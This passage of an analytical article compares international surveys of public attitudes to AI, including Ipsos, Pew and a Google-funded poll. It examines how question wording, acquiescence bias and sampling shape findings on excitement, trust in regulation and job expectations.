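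Both results could describe the same public. Ipsos's 38% excited could consist of everyone in Pew's "more excited" group (10%) and 28 of the 38 percentage points in the middle group, with nobody from the "more concerned" group. Its 64% nervous could consist of the 50% who are more concerned and 14 points from the middle group. Other breakdowns would also work, since neither organisation asked the other's question.

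The Google survey has no middle answer, so respondents have to lean towards excitement or concern. Among Americans, 6% were excited about AI's possibilities, 27% were mostly excited but somewhat concerned, 34% were mostly concerned but somewhat excited, and 32% were only concerned. A third of Americans leaned towards excitement, and two-thirds felt at least some excitement. Pew also recruits its American panel from random addresses, so the difference between its 10% and Google's 33% is probably due mainly to the questions.

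The choice of question also affects results worldwide. In 13 of the Monitor's 30 countries, more than half of respondents were excited in 2025. Pew found no country where more than three in ten were mainly excited. In its median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, because agreeing is polite or takes less effort than thinking about it. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It raises the share of people who agree with each statement in a list, even when the statements express opposing views. If the habit is more common in some countries than in others, it also distorts comparisons between them. Pew's question about mood avoids the problem because it doesn't ask people whether they agree with a statement.

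India and Japan are the obvious places to look for it. The table sets their nervousness and excitement beside three other statements from the same list in Ipsos's 2025 wave:

| Share who agree, 2025 | Country average | India | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 53% | 65% | 29% | 64% |
| AI products make me excited | 52% | 65% | 46% | 38% |
| I trust people not to discriminate | 45% | 66% | 30% | 33% |
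| I trust companies using AI with my data | 48% | 66% | 31% | 33% |
| AI products should have to disclose that they use AI | 79% | 67% | 66% | 79% |

Indian agreement with twelve statements in the 2025 wave stayed between 65% and 67%, while American agreement ranged from 31% to 79%. Many Indian respondents probably gave the same answer throughout, since fear of AI, faith in other people's fairness and support for disclosure rules are unlikely to be equally common. Most Indian respondents spoke to an interviewer face to face, which may encourage agreement.

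This casts doubt on the 14-point rise in Indian nervousness that Stanford HAI made a highlight of the 2026 AI Index. In 2024, Indian agreement was between 60% and 65% on nine of the ten statements for which Ipsos gives figures, and 51% on the tenth, which was about nervousness. A year later, nervousness had risen to a similar level to the rest. Indians may have become more nervous about AI, or respondents may have paid less attention to what each statement said.

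Subtracting one feeling from the other removes much of the problem, because a habit of agreeing raises both. In the Monitor, the percentage of Indians who are excited minus the percentage who are nervous is zero. In Pew's survey, 16% of Indians were mainly excited and 19% mainly concerned, a difference of minus 3 points. Indian feelings are evenly balanced on this measure in both surveys.

In Japan, agreement was below the average across countries on all twelve Ipsos statements, which would fit a general reluctance to agree. But such a reluctance should lower both excitement and nervousness, so it cannot easily explain why excitement was 17 points higher. The other surveys found more concern than excitement. In Pew's survey, 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited, and in the Google survey 55% leaned towards concern. Perhaps the Japanese are calm about AI products but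 worried about AI more broadly, or perhaps the word for "nervous" is stronger in translation, but no survey has tested either explanation.

Across the 21 countries in both the Monitor and the Pew survey, the correlation between Ipsos's nervous share and Pew's "more concerned" share is only 0.27. It rises to 0.47 when both surveys are scored as excitement minus worry, so acquiescence probably accounts for some of the disagreement, though far from all of it.

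### Who answers the questions

Sampling matters most in poorer countries. In the Google survey, 88% of Nigerians and 86% of Indians said they had used an AI tool in the past year. A few months earlier, Pew had found that only 61% of Nigerians and 46% of Indians had heard or read anything about AI. The two surveys cannot both describe the whole population, and the Google survey reached only people who are online. Two-thirds of the urban Indians in the Monitor's sample said they had a good understanding of AI, while 14% of Pew's Indian respondents had heard a lot about it.

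People who are easy to reach online also tend to like AI more. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education were generally more concerned about it.

Much of the enthusiasm that Ipsos reports in Latin America may reflect whom it can reach there. In the Monitor, whose Brazilian sample leans urban and affluent, 57% of Brazilians were excited and 46% nervous, compared with 31% and 64% of Canadians. In Pew's survey, which interviewed Brazilians face to face, the two countries were almost identical, with 10% of Brazilians and 9% of Canadians mainly excited, and 48% and 45% mainly concerned.

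The Melbourne–KPMG survey offers some evidence on the other side. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, according to Stanford HAI, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI at work followed the same pattern. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. But such controls can only adjust for differences among people who took the survey, and Indian labourers without internet access were not among them.

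### Trust in government to regulate AI

Stanford HAI also highlighted that Americans ranked last in the 2025 Monitor for trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly. But their 31% was only just behind Japan at 32% and Hungary at 33%. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in the United States, 2,000 in Japan and 500 in Hungary. Its published precision for samples of those sizes implies that chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points between the United States and Japan, and about 6 between the United States and Hungary. The survey therefore cannot show which of the three is last, though it does show that trust is low in all of them. Britain, the next-lowest country, was at 39%.

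Pew asked Americans a similar question in the same fortnight and found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Five other countries scored lower, with Greece last at 22%. The gap between the two surveys is much wider in some other countries, and it runs in both directions:

| Share who trust their own government (Ipsos) or country (Pew) to regulate AI, 2025 | Ipsos | Pew |
|---|---|---|
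| United States | 31% | 44% |
| Japan | 32% | 41% |
| Hungary | 33% | 56% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% |
| India | 65% | 89% |

Pew's question used the word "effectively" where Ipsos's used "responsibly". A government could write sensible rules but fail to enforce them, or strictly enforce bad ones. Pew also asked about the country rather than its government, and it counted "some trust" as trust. Most of the 44% of Americans it counted as trusting gave that answer, and only 8% of Americans had a lot of trust.

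For the United States, the most important difference may be that the Monitor asked about the government and Pew asked about the country. The Google survey also asked about the government, and 31% of Americans had at least some confidence in it to oversee AI in the public interest. That is the same share as in the Monitor, even though the Google survey used a random sample. France was slightly lower, at 29%. Party loyalty matters too. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic, so a change of president could move the national figure without any change in AI policy.

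Pew's figures also weaken the idea that trust in government explains why some countries are so positive about AI. Across the 21 countries in both polls, the correlation between trust and Ipsos's benefits question is 0.75 using Ipsos's trust figure, but 0.26 using Pew's. The Ipsos correlation is probably higher partly because the same people answered both questions in the same agree-or-disagree format. Trust and enthusiasm do seem to be linked among individuals, since Poushter and colleagues found that people enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

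### Do people want more regulation?

Support for regulation depends heavily on the alternative offered in the question. The Google survey asked which was more important, "fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" or "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". Across the 21 countries, 58% chose innovation and 41% regulation. Among Americans, the split was 53% to 44%.

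This wording favours innovation by linking it to medical progress. It links regulation to protecting industries, a goal that many supporters of AI rules would not recognise as theirs. The question does not mention safety, privacy, fraud or children. Someone who wants both strict testing of new models and new medicines has no suitable answer. Google, which paid for the survey, develops AI and has an obvious interest in the result.

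Some Americans who preferred innovation to regulation were also critical of AI companies. In the same Ipsos survey, 58% of Americans said technology companies were introducing AI irresponsibly and without considering the consequences. At least a tenth of Americans must therefore have given that answer and also preferred innovation to regulation.

A survey of all 50 American states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50) asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% thought it would not go far enough, 27% thought too far, and about a third were not sure. Worry about too little regulation was more common than worry about too much in every state and among both Republicans (40% to 28%) and Democrats (45% to 27%). It was by far the strongest among people aged 65 and over (51% to 16%).

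The CHIP50 question includes no trade-off. It also mixes what people want with what they expect, because a person who favours light rules may still think Congress will do even less. The Monitor's disclosure question includes no trade-off either, which may help explain why 79% of Americans agreed that AI products should have to disclose their use of AI. None of the three results shows how many people would accept slower medical research or more expensive products in return for stricter rules.

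The surveys even differ on whether people trust governments more than companies. In the 2025 Monitor, Ipsos reported that 54% trusted their government to regulate AI and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In the Google survey, 74% had at least some confidence in technology companies to oversee AI's development in the public interest, and 57% had at least some in their government. The Ipsos question about companies covered only data protection, a narrower task on which companies have a poor reputation. The Google survey also offered three positive answers ("total", "a lot" and "some" confidence) and only two negative ones.

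### Where the surveys agree

Some results hold across surveys with different wording and samples. Americans and Canadians are among the most worried people in the Monitor, the Pew survey and the Google survey, and South Koreans are among the least worried. In Pew's survey, 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries.

Polls just as consistently find Americans pessimistic about jobs, although the percentages vary. In the 2025 Monitor, 43% of Americans expected AI to make the job market worse within three to five years and 20% expected it to improve. When Pew asked in August 2024 about the next 20 years, 64% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. In the Google survey, which had no neutral answer, 67% thought workplace AI would eliminate jobs and hurt workers.

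Pew put the same questions to 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts, all of whom had written or presented work at AI conferences. Only 39% of them expected fewer jobs. 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The experts know more about the technology, but they also make their living from it. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

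Outside North America, even whether people seem optimistic or pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs can depend on the question. South Korea was the most pessimistic of the 30 countries in the 2025 Monitor, with 53% expecting AI to make the job market worse and 14% expecting it to improve. Six months later, in the Google survey, 63% of South Koreans chose the statement that AI would "create new jobs and new ways of working, ultimately helping workers". Ipsos ran both surveys with online samples. The Google statement combines new jobs with new ways of working, so someone who expects fewer jobs but better tools could reasonably choose it.
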